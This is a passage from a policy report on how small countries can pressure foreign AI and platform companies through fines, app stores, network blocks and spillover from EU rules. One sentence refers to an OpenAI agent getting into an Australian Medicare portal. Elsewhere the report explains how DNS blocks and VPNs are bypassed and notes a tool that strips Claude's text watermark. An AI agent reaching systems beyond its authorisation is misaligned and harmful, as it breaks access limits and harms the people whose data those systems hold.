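The maximum penalty was A$687,500. Justice Wheelahan approved a figure near it because the penalty should deter a substantial corporation and not become "simply a cost of doing business". But three years of litigation cost X Corp only A$139,500 more than the original fine, plus its own lawyers' fees. That is trivial for a company of its size, so other companies could reasonably conclude that delay costs little.

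The case also casts doubt on the daily penalties that eSafety advertises. The breach lasted 37 days, yet the parties agreed on a single maximum of A$687,500, and the judge accepted it. A law creating a similar power should state whether the penalty accrues each day, and that the duty to answer passes to any company that takes over the service. The successor rule matters for AI companies because they reorganise often. OpenAI, for example, restructured its for-profit business in 2025.

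eSafety had less success when it tried to control what X showed outside Australia. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. eSafety ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove it from 65 web addresses. X blocked those addresses for users in Australia. eSafety said this was not enough, because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country. A judge temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from everyone in the world. Three weeks later, in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the same judge, Justice Kennett, refused to extend the order.

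Justice Kennett accepted part of eSafety's argument. The law defines removal as making material inaccessible to users in Australia, and he read that to include people in Australia who use a VPN. X's local block therefore did not fully remove the video, and only worldwide removal would have.

But the law required only reasonable steps, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on who else is affected. A worldwide order would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see. That would clash with the "comity of nations", the principle that states leave each other to govern their own affairs. Justice Kennett thought parliament would have to state clearly that it wanted this, and it had not. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order.

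The ruling was preliminary, and eSafety dropped the case the following month, but the court's reasoning still fits the distinction between separable and inseparable demands. A court can order a lab to check ages in one country, but an order to retrain a model for the whole world would face the same objection as the order against X. Courts in other common-law countries would probably find the judgment persuasive.

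Some courts are willing to issue orders that apply outside their own country. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then went to a federal court in California, which ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States.

Meta and Reddit removed the stabbing video from their platforms altogether after informal requests and notices, according to eSafety's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. Justice Kennett noted that X could also have justified removing it altogether, and that doing so would not have broken American law, but the court would not order X to do it. Officials who want a worldwide change have a better chance of getting it by asking than by suing.

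### The Digital Duty of Care Act

The Digital Duty of Care Act, which Australia passed in November 2026, moves away from such disputes over individual posts. It requires companies to find and reduce foreseeable risks before anyone is hurt. They must also identify major design changes that create new harms, such as endless scrolling, and strengthen protection for under-18s against material on suicide and eating disorders, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026).

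The lower house added a provision on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage users to depend on them instead of human relationships. Services would have to protect children from such chatbots, but children could still use AI, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The provision regulates how companion services behave more directly than an age check does. Compliance is also harder to judge, since a regulator would have to decide when a friendly reply starts to encourage dependence.

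The first powers took effect in December. eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that are predominantly for making fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. This test would probably leave out general-purpose chatbots, as would Google's proposed wording on pornography, so the general duty has to cover them.

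A small country considering copying the September draft should think about staffing. The law firm Mallesons (2026) wrote that the new regime would replace the existing codes and the Expectations. An official can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot asks for a user's age, as the codes require. But deciding whether a company took sufficient care to foresee a harm takes experts, internal documents and probably a trial, even if the maximum fine is 5% of global revenue.

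### Brazil, Nigeria and the Netherlands

Brazil collected fines from X by freezing local assets and blocking the service. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over orders to block user accounts. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes demanded that X name a legal representative, and when it did not, he ordered internet providers to block it from 30 August. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and had about 18 million reais (US$3.3 million) transferred from X's and Starlink's accounts to the state.

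X complied by blocking the accounts, naming a representative and paying the remaining fines, which brought the total to about 28.6 million reais (just over US$5 million). The judge lifted the ban on 8 October, after 39 days. The fines were small compared with the temporary loss of one of X's largest markets, where it had more than 20 million users, some of whom moved to rival networks during the ban.

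Most small countries could order a block, but few could copy the seizure. A lab's large investors may have local assets. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells software nearly everywhere. But the two are separate companies, and a court that took Microsoft's money for OpenAI's conduct would alarm foreign investors. Moraes drew criticism for doing this to Starlink, even though Musk controlled both Starlink and X.

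Nigeria used large fines and then negotiated. Its consumer protection agency fined Meta US$220 million in July 2024 over how WhatsApp handled Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta had warned it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. Separately, Nigeria's data protection commission fined Meta US$32.8 million in February 2025 and ordered it to change its practices. Meta challenged that decision, and in October the two sides told a court they had agreed to settle.

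Meta's services stayed in Nigeria despite its warning, much as Google's stayed in Australia after a similar warning in 2021. The large fine let the commission accept less money in exchange for better conduct, but because the settlement was private, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it got the money or the conduct. Nigeria also has more than 200 million people, and a country of three million that imposed a fine of that size would risk Meta carrying out its threat to leave.

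The Netherlands used recurring penalties to get Apple to change its payment terms for dating apps there. In 2021 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, ordered Apple to let dating apps take payments outside its own system. Apple missed the January 2022 deadline and owed €5 million for each week it failed to comply, up to €50 million. It reached that limit in March. ACM had meanwhile raised the possibility of a new order with higher penalties, and in June it accepted Apple's revised terms. A Dutch court upheld the penalties in 2025.

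Apple changed its rules only for dating apps in the Dutch App Store. It allowed the alternative payment method the authority had ordered, but charged a 27% commission on outside payments, compared with 30% on its own. Apple therefore kept most of its income, and developers got only a small discount. Similarly, an official who orders a lab to offer an age check without specifying how well it must work may get one that does little.

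Recurring penalties work better here than a single fine because each week of delay costs the company more. Once Apple reached the cap on its total penalty, though, further delay cost it nothing until the Dutch authority issued a new order. Apple also has business across the EU, so it could not ignore the debt as Clearview did. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, and Apple might have fought longer over a market a tenth of that size.

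### Formal powers in a country of five million

Of eSafety's powers, the power to ask questions is the most useful to a country of five million or fewer, because answering costs a company so little. Suppose a lab would spend $100,000 answering a list of questions and the country can fine it $10 million for refusing. If the country has a 1% chance of collecting the fine, refusing has an expected cost of $100,000, the same as answering. That expected cost would give the lab almost no reason to spend $2 million on an age check.

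The lab may still worry that fifty other countries will send their own lists of questions. An official can reduce that burden by copying eSafety's questions, which companion services have already answered, and asking separately for figures on local users. The regulator should also protect trade secrets in the replies. The Australian court kept X Corp's answers confidential because they could have helped offenders evade its detection systems, but eSafety can publish summaries.

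For other demands, the statute should include a penalty that the government can enforce within the country. For example, it could require companies to name a local representative and bar public bodies and licensed firms from buying from any company that has none. Free users would keep their access, but the lab could lose the $10 million a year from its business customers in the earlier example. Those customers would have to find another supplier, so the government should give them notice and check that one exists.

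If the law keeps an unpaid fine enforceable and adds interest, a lab that ignored the country for five years would have to settle the debt before opening an office or bidding for a public contract there. This mainly helps countries that a lab might one day want to enter, so a Pacific island of 100,000 people would probably never collect.

Litigation is a heavier burden for a small government than for the company it sues. eSafety had to win in court twice before X Corp admitted its breach, and the agreed A$100,000 was only a contribution to eSafety's costs. A justice ministry with a dozen lawyers can't spend three years on one list of questions. It can shorten the litigation if its law includes a clause on successor companies, a single definition of online services and a fixed daily penalty, because X Corp's arguments, both successful and unsuccessful, were about the wording of the law.

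Even a mild step can lead a company to leave a country. Chub AI blocked Australia after receiving a list of questions, before eSafety had fined it or ordered it to do anything. An official should therefore decide whether the country could do without the service before sending the first notice.

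## Going through app stores, search engines and network operators

A lab with no office in a country can ignore notices from its government, but the lab's customers there reach the product through other companies. They download the app from Apple or Google, find the website through a search engine, and connect over a local operator's network. An official can ask these gatekeepers to withdraw an app, delete a search result or block a web address, none of which requires the lab's consent.

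### Why a store gives way more easily than a developer

In August 2025 eSafety sent a formal warning to the Portuguese owner of OmeTV, a video app that pairs strangers at random and that adults were using to groom Australian children. The owner never engaged with the regulator. eSafety also wrote to Apple and Google, reminding them of their duties under Australia's code for app stores. eSafety reported that both companies removed OmeTV from their Australian stores after some weeks of discussion. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2025) dates the announcement to 28 October.

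OmeTV isn't an AI service, but its removal is the clearest example of the method because it went ahead without any response from the owner.

Apple and Google had more to lose from a dispute than OmeTV's owner did. In the hypothetical country of five million, the lab earns $18 million a year from subscriptions. If half of that goes through the app stores and they keep 30%, the lab's app earns them $2.7 million a year. They would lose at most that much by removing it, and only gradually. Their other business in the country, such as phones, games and advertising, is probably worth many times more. A fine that a lab could ignore may therefore be enough to make a store remove the app.

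The argument is weaker for smaller countries. Apple and Google have offices in Australia and Singapore, but a country of 300,000 may have only shops that resell their phones and firms that buy Google's advertising. Apple doesn't run a separate app store for every country. People in Liechtenstein, Monaco and Andorra use another country's store, so Apple has no local store to remove an app from.

Network operators are easier to reach because even a very small country licenses its own, and they have staff, masts and cables on its territory. There may be only two or three of them, so a regulator can order a block with a few letters.

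### Legal powers over gatekeepers

Australian law gives eSafety two ways to put pressure on a store or search engine, the first of which is an order about a particular app or link. eSafety's *Online Content Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) describes the app removal notice, which gives a store 24 hours to withdraw an app, and the link deletion notice, which gives a search engine 24 hours to stop providing a link. eSafety can issue these notices only for the most serious class of material, such as child sexual abuse or incitement to terrorism. It can do so only if Australians could access such material through the app or link at least twice in the past 12 months and the provider ignored at least one earlier removal notice. A company that disobeys faces a maximum penalty of A$782,500 at the rates in the guidance.

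These orders are better suited to obscure websites that don't respond to letters than to chatbots. The app removal notice covers apps that help people post, share or send illegal material, but a chatbot writes its answers itself. Advice that encourages a teenager to stop eating would probably not count as the most serious class of material either.

The second way is to give the gatekeepers duties of their own, as the industry codes do. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, app stores must take appropriate steps to stop under-18s from downloading apps rated R18+ and make sure apps carry the right rating. Search engines must blur pornography and high-impact violence for people who aren't logged in, and show a helpline first when someone searches for suicide. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million, more than 60 times the maximum for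 ignoring an order. eSafety relied on the app store code in the OmeTV case.

On 2 March 2026, a week before the age rules for chatbots took effect, eSafety warned that it might use these powers against AI services that ignored the rules. It told Reuters that its options included "action in respect of gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores", according to The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. Reuters had found that most of the 50 popular AI products it reviewed had not announced any steps to comply. Apple did not respond to Reuters, and Google declined to comment.

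eSafety followed the warning with limited action. In June it was examining whether stores and search engines were meeting their duties over "nudify" apps, eSafety said. The threat of delisting, which may have moved the Argentine nudify service, works best against a site that strangers find through a search. It would do much less to ChatGPT, whose users already know its name.

The regulator, eSafety, counts app stores, search engines and Hugging Face as gatekeepers. It sees Hugging Face as much like an app store and can take action if the company fails to enforce its new terms.

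### Steps for an official

A small country could connect a gatekeeper's duty to the notices in the last section. Its law might say that a store must stop offering an app to local accounts if the developer has ignored a lawful notice for 30 days. The country then has an answer to silence, which was the main weakness of its fines. The official would proceed as follows:

1. Identify the rule that the product breaks and the power that covers the gatekeeper. If no such power exists, look for a breach of the store's own terms.
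2. Write to the developer first, with a deadline, and keep proof of delivery.
3. Send the store the notice, the evidence and the app's exact name, and ask it to remove the app from the national store only. A demand for worldwide removal would raise the same objections as eSafety's order against X.
4. Publish the conditions for the app's return on the same day, with a test for each one.

Officials tend to neglect the last step, setting conditions. Without them, the developer doesn't know what to fix, and the regulator may have to accept whatever the developer offers.

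### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the app fell short of Korean law and that fixing it would take considerable time. It recommended a temporary suspension, which DeepSeek accepted, and the app was removed from local stores on 15 February, according to Fortune (2025). The removal covered both Apple's and Google's stores, according to PBS NewsHour's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

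South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek stopped new downloads, but existing users could keep using the app, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025). Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that in April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched. The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days.

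DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version, but it had only partly followed the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Users could now refuse to let DeepSeek send their data to certain companies in China and the United States. The regulator said that DeepSeek itself had chosen to return and was free to do so, according to The Sun's *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*.

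South Korea got a quick result because DeepSeek cooperated, but the voluntary suspension also let DeepSeek decide when it had done enough. The changes it made were all separable.

DeepSeek cooperated much less with Italy than with South Korea. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked the company about its data practices on 28 January 2025, and the app vanished from the Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Unlike South Korea's recommendation, the order was backed by the GDPR, but in the following weeks it did not lead to a revised policy like the Korean one. A regulator gains more when a developer wants to return to its market than it does from strong legal powers over a developer that denies operating there.

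The Garante did better with OpenAI in 2023. After a similar order at the end of March, OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It reopened the service on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data, and an age confirmation step for Italian users, which a child could simply click through. OpenAI made these changes within a month in response to one national regulator, though that regulator could also rely on a law covering the whole EU.

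A country of five million with a GDPR-style law could copy the Korean approach cheaply, because the approach takes a short investigation and a letter. The country should expect the company to provide a translated privacy policy and perhaps an opt-out. It should also write down which recommendations the company must follow before the app returns.

### Age checks in the stores: Singapore, Australia and Brazil

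Singapore, with about six million people, is the only small country in these cases that has put formal duties on app stores. The Star's *App stores to screen age of Singapore users* (2025) reported that the country's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced a code for app stores in January 2025 and called them "key gateways" to apps. The code took effect on 31 March 2025 with a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* (2025).

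Singapore did this by adding stores to its Broadcasting Act of 1994. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains that the change also lets IMDA tell a store to disable Singapore users' access to egregious content. According to a draft of IMDA's *Code of Practice for Online Safety*, IMDA first designates the stores that the code will bind, then issues the code. A country with an old broadcasting or telecommunications act could try the same amendment, which is much shorter than an AI law.

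The stores must keep children under 12 from downloading apps rated for older users, and under-18s from adult apps. They had to check users' ages from 1 April 2026, according to IMDA's *Keeping Young Users Safe Online*. Biometric Update's *App stores reveal age verification, estimation methods to meet Singapore requirements* lists several methods the regulator accepts, including age estimates from a photograph of the face, digital identity documents and credit cards.

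From 24 February, Apple blocked users in Singapore, Australia and Brazil from downloading apps rated 18+ unless it had confirmed that they were adults, as MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026) reported. Its deadline in Australia was not until 9 September. Information Age's *Apple begins App Store age checks in Australia* described the three countries as proving grounds for the age-check technology.

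Singapore's contribution to this success is hard to isolate because Apple needed the system for Australia and Brazil anyway. Singapore also matters more to American technology companies than its population would suggest. But now that the system exists, asking Apple to switch it on for a fourth country is a much smaller request than Singapore's was.

An app store's age check works only if the app has the right rating, and a child it blocks can still open the chatbot's website. General-purpose assistants are usually rated below 18+, so the check would let a 14-year-old through. Talkie, a companion chatbot, was rated 18+ in both Apple's and Google's stores, yet reporters found that its characters had sent sexual messages to children. Talkie itself relied on users to state their own age.

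Brazilian law stops app stores from offering children apps with loot boxes, which are random prizes that players pay for, so Apple raises the rating of such apps to 18+ in its Brazilian store. A small country could pass a similar rule for companion chatbots and ask the stores to apply it to local accounts. Developers wouldn't have to retrain their models or reply to the government.

The stores can also make it cheaper for the lab to meet a demand. eSafety reported in July 2026 that Apple and Google had built tools that give an app a user's age range, such as 16 to 17, without a birth date or identity document, and that both had chosen Australia as a pilot market. Google's version works only if parents choose to share the range. A lab that receives the range could switch on its existing settings for teenagers instead of building an age check. In the earlier model, halving the $2 million cost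 of compliance was enough to make the lab comply without the threat of a block. An official should therefore ask the stores for these tools before asking the lab for the age check.

### Talkie and the stores' own rules

Apple withdrew the companion app Talkie from its store worldwide in November 2026 over allegations published by ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). No government had ordered the removal. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users at the time. Its maker, the Shanghai company MiniMax, also develops general models for programming, which makes it closer to a frontier lab than the other companion companies in these cases.

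By 18 November, Apple appears to have removed Talkie from all 51 national app stores that offered it, according to tracking data quoted in Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026). The journalists' reports appeared a week later, so their questions to Apple may have been enough to prompt the removal. Faisal's article notes that Talkie stayed on Google Play and on the web, and that installed copies kept working. Days after Apple's removal, Talkie also blocked web users in Australia and the UK, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026).

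Apple applied its own rules, so users in every country lost the app. MiniMax blocked its website only in two countries with active online-safety regulators, possibly to avoid those regulators. Children in a small country without such a regulator were therefore protected from the iPhone app but could still use the website.

An official can complain to an app store under the store's own rules, without any local statute. Because those rules apply worldwide, the store could remove the app everywhere. The complaint needs the kind of evidence the journalists had, such as saved conversations from test accounts with the dates and stated ages. A ministry in a country of 300,000 can collect that in a week. The store may not read it as attentively as questions from a large newsroom, so the ministry may do well to send the file to a newsroom too.

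### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images of women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X notices asking for stronger safeguards. The regulator said X's reply dealt mainly with how users could report images and did not address the risks in Grok's design, according to Saudi Gazette's *Malaysia and Indonesia block Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok over explicit content* (2026).

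On 8 January xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers (BOL News, *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content*, 2026). Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026).

A few days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them undressed (Abo Marq, 2026, *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*). X applied that limit to all users worldwide, but promised to block requests for new images of real people in underwear or swimwear only in countries where such images are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X gave them assurances.

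The second half of X's answer matters more to a small country. Where no law banned such images, X had committed only to the limit on editing. A country that makes them illegal can write to X, quote its new statute and ask for the restriction X says it applies where they are illegal. This takes one amendment to the criminal code, and X has already built the feature.

Indonesia and Malaysia were not solely responsible for the worldwide limit. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer had called the images "disgraceful", the regulator Ofcom was about to decide how to respond, and the British technology secretary supported calls for a block. Indonesia also has more than 280 million people and Malaysia about 35 million, and if a country of two million had blocked Grok alone, xAI might not have noticed for some time. Even after the scandal, Reuters found in March that Grok still had no age checks or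 text filters in Australia.

### How blocks work and how people avoid them

A network operator can block a service in two common ways. The cheaper one uses the domain name system, the directory that turns a web address into a server's number. The operator's directory gives no answer for the blocked address. A user can get round this in about a minute by choosing another directory in the phone's settings.

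The operator can also refuse to carry traffic to the server's IP address. This is harder to avoid, but many websites share servers with others, so the block may also cut off access to a local newspaper or a hospital's booking page. A VPN defeats both methods, because the operator sees only a connection to the VPN company.

| Measure | What it stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a national app store | New downloads and updates | Installed copies, the website, programming access |
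| Deletion of a search result | Finding the site by searching | Typing the address, opening the app |
| Block in the operator's directory | Most visits over local networks | Another directory, a VPN |
| Block on the server's number | Visits through any directory, and other sites on that server | A VPN |

A block or removal may cover only part of a product. Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia blocked X itself, so people could still send requests to Grok there. Australians could still use OmeTV in a web browser after app stores removed it, according to The Daily Aus' *OmeTV removed from app stores over child grooming concerns*. People can also get around a removal by changing the country of their store account or, on an Android phone, installing a copy from a website. Users who keep the old version of a removed app receive no security updates.

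A state may not control the satellite internet operators that serve it. When Brazil ordered operators to block X in 2024, Starlink at first told the telecoms regulator that it would not comply, then gave way a few days later. Brazil could threaten Starlink's licence and had already frozen its accounts. A small island that depends on Starlink for internet access has much less leverage.

Even a block that people can bypass keeps out most casual users, many of whom won't bother with a VPN. That may be enough to keep young children off a companion chatbot, but it is much less useful for stopping determined adults from making abusive images.

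### What a removal costs the lab, and the country

Removing a lab's app from app stores puts far less pressure on the lab than the block in the earlier model. Suppose that 5% of the 75,000 subscribers in the country of five million cancel each month and the same number join, half of them through the app. If the people who would have joined through the app don't use the website instead, the lab loses 1,875 new subscribers a month. Over six months, it loses about $0.8 million in revenue, compared with $9 million under a full block.

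Together with the expected fine of $1 million, the removal brings the cost of ignoring the demand to $1.8 million, still less than the $2 million cost of complying. In the seventh month, ignoring the demand becomes more expensive than complying, so the lab should comply. DeepSeek returned to South Korea after little more than two months, although its chatbot was free, so a company may value growth and reputation more than this calculation allows. The outcome still depends heavily on the country's patience, and the minister will probably face calls to end the dispute long before the seventh month.

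A full block costs both the lab and the country more. Subscribers at least stop paying, but the other 1.4 million users save nothing. If the free version is worth only $3 a month to each of them, they lose about $26 million in six months, almost three times the lab's loss. Many of them would be students and small firms that broke no rule.

Labs usually run their chatbot and their API from different web addresses, so the official can spare businesses by ordering a block on the chatbot's address alone. A bank's assistant that uses the API then keeps working, but the lab also keeps its $10 million a year from business customers, which weakens the pressure. If the order covers both addresses, a hospital with its own servers loses the service, while a bank that runs its software on a foreign cloud may not notice, because its requests never pass through the country's network. The official should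 ask large users how their systems connect before drafting the order.

### Where the method stops

Apple and Google are foreign companies and can refuse requests to remove an app. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both of them as illegal content because it sent users' data to China. EU law required them to examine the report but left the decision to them, and neither announced a removal. A Caribbean ombudsman has less leverage than a commissioner in the EU's largest economy and may get no reply at all. The companies also worry about precedent, since every removal invites requests from other governments, including those that want to silence critics.

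Google also competes with the other labs and would benefit from removing their chatbots, so an official who relies on Google should check that it holds its own chatbot, Gemini, to the same standard. Removing Gemini from the store would do little about the many Android phones that come with it installed. For those, the official would have to ask Google to switch Gemini off for local accounts, or persuade the operators and shops that sell the phones to ask Google to do so.

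Some models have no gatekeeper for a regulator to approach. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a Korean firm could run a copy on its own computers throughout the suspension. Doing so kept its customers' data out of China, as the regulator wanted. It would not have helped if the regulator had been worried about the model's answers, because the copy would give the same ones.

Distributors can't influence how a lab trains or tests a model either. Apple can decide whether to sell an app, and a developer that wants its app back in the store may add a warning, an age check or a filter. None of the cases here shows a lab retraining a model to get back into one country's store.

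Acting through app stores, search engines or network operators would not have stopped the Medicare breach either. OpenAI's agent worked from the company's own systems and needed no Australian customer, app or search result to get into the portal, so blocking ChatGPT in Australia would not have kept it out. A government can block connections to its own websites from addresses that a lab is known to use, but the next agent may use a different address, and the government would still need to fix the weakness in the portal.

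## Benefiting from rules made by larger regulators

A country of five million is unlikely to get a lab to retrain a model, but the lab may do so for the European Union and then offer the same model everywhere. This is an example of spillover, in which a country benefits because a lab changed its conduct to satisfy a regulator elsewhere. Spillover requires no effort or expense from the small country, and it may be the only help available against harms that depend on how a model behaves everywhere. But because the lab designed the change for another regulator, parts of it apply only in that regulator's jurisdiction. Asking a lab to extend those parts is a much smaller request than asking for the change itself.

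### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012 and set out five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and a preference for strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't move elsewhere to avoid them, and it must not be worthwhile to make regional versions of the product. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

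The EU's market is easily large enough to influence labs. The EU has 450 million consumers (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). Under the per-person assumptions used earlier, a lab would earn about $1.6 billion a year there. The $50 million training change that no country of five million could obtain would cost the lab about 3% of that.

The EU's capacity to enforce its AI rules is more doubtful. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

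A company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere doesn't have to change anything to comply with a weaker one. The EU is stricter than American states on some points, such as marking AI-generated text, but New York gives labs less time than the EU does to report some incidents.

Companies can't escape rules by moving their offices if the rules apply wherever their customers are. The EU's AI Act applies to a Californian lab that offers a model in the EU, wherever the lab trained it. The Act regulates models that a lab uses only internally less strictly, because research is exempt.

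Divisibility decides most cases, and the clearest evidence on it comes from Anthropic. The AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a way machines can detect. Anthropic does this with a watermark, a statistical pattern in Claude's choice of words. Where several words would do equally well, Claude normally picks one at random. The watermark makes that choice depend on a secret key, so anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote a passage.

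Anthropic introduced Claude's text watermark to comply with EU law but applied it worldwide because it lacked a "durable way to scope it by region", according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). This is surprising, because the watermark changes how the software selects words and does not require a separately trained model for Europe. A possible reason, which Anthropic did not give, is that EU law can cover output that people use in the EU, and a paragraph written in Peru may end up on a French website.

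The marking may not stay worldwide. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, and some customers want a narrower version. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, reported complaints from small businesses that the marking goes further than the Act requires. One developer has released a tool to remove it.

Companies often divide their products by region when they can. When the EU's Digital Markets Act forced Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them only in the EU, excluding even Norway. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes American firms making Europe-only versions of their services as their resistance to EU digital rules grew.

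Whether a larger regulator's rule also benefits small countries can depend on how the lab complies. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a lab trains its model to refuse such requests, the model will refuse them in every country, but if the lab adds a filter instead, it can limit the filter to Europe.

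### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung applied these conditions to the draft AI Act in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They tentatively forecast that companies would apply parts of it outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought the effect was most likely among large American companies with "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Such systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

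Nobody can test that part of the forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. Their comments on other kinds of AI have held up better. They noted that general-purpose models, then called foundation models, might also show a Brussels effect, and that lawmakers might add rules for them. Lawmakers did add rules, and the best evidence of companies applying the Act abroad now concerns those models and the content they produce.

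An earlier suggestion was that labels on AI-generated content might spread because removing them would look dishonest, but Anthropic's watermark spread for a more practical reason. In Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*, Amy Worley of the consultancy Berkeley Research Group said the Act's transparency notices had spread too, but gave no figures.

The forecast was too confident that other countries would copy the EU's rules, since few have written similar laws. Its prediction that the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU was right about the federal government. But several states have since passed laws on frontier models, and one of New York's deadlines is shorter than the EU's.

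### Companies that cite the AI Act

A 2026 study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation is the broadest attempt to measure the effect among companies. It covers 2,973 companies worldwide. Among those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called this a Brussels effect that was visible but not yet broad, Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

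The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies, because 13% of the companies sampled had a formal AI governance framework and 53% of those cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 were outside the EU, roughly 3% of the whole sample, and 35% of those 96 were American.

Almost none of these companies came from places like a small country outside Europe. North America accounted for just under 40% of the non-EU companies, Asia for about 28% and European countries outside the EU for about 24%. The remaining 8% or so came from everywhere else, which would be about eight companies.

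The Act also covers companies headquartered outside the EU if people use their AI systems in the EU, so many of the 96 may simply have been describing a legal duty. The figures would show a Brussels effect only if the companies also followed the Act in countries where it doesn't apply, and citing the Act doesn't establish that they did.

Citing the EU AI Act also doesn't show that a company behaves differently. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, which describes an earlier report from the same project, says the underlying database uses public disclosures and companies' survey answers. Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. But only 12.4% of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out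 how to carry out the reviews.

Officials can use a company's public statement that it follows a larger regulator's rules. For example, if a bank's foreign software supplier says in its annual report that it follows the EU AI Act, the bank can ask the supplier to put that promise in their contract.

### The code of practice and the labs' safety documents

For frontier labs, the most relevant EU text is a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

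Meta declined to sign the code. No Chinese company is on the list of signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have taken no public position, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if they offer models in the EU, but they have to prove their compliance in some other way. A small country whose residents mostly use Chinese models should therefore expect less benefit from the code.

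Signing is also a poor guide to a company's performance. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Mistral, a French signatory, the lowest score of the nine companies it graded, and found that it had published no safety framework. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* criticised signatories for publishing little about their training data before the Commission could enforce the rule. OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training data, according to its help page on the AI Act.

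The safety chapter requires a company to write down how it assesses and limits severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this for the EU and California in a single public document. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the risk is still too high after safeguards.

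Such a decision protects people everywhere because it applies to the model itself, not a regional version. Other promises in the framework are narrower. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reason to think its earlier judgment no longer holds. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU and an American company in the United States, but the framework names no company responsible for other countries.

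According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it meets California's law and other legal requirements, and its separate Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it considers best practice. Both documents are public.

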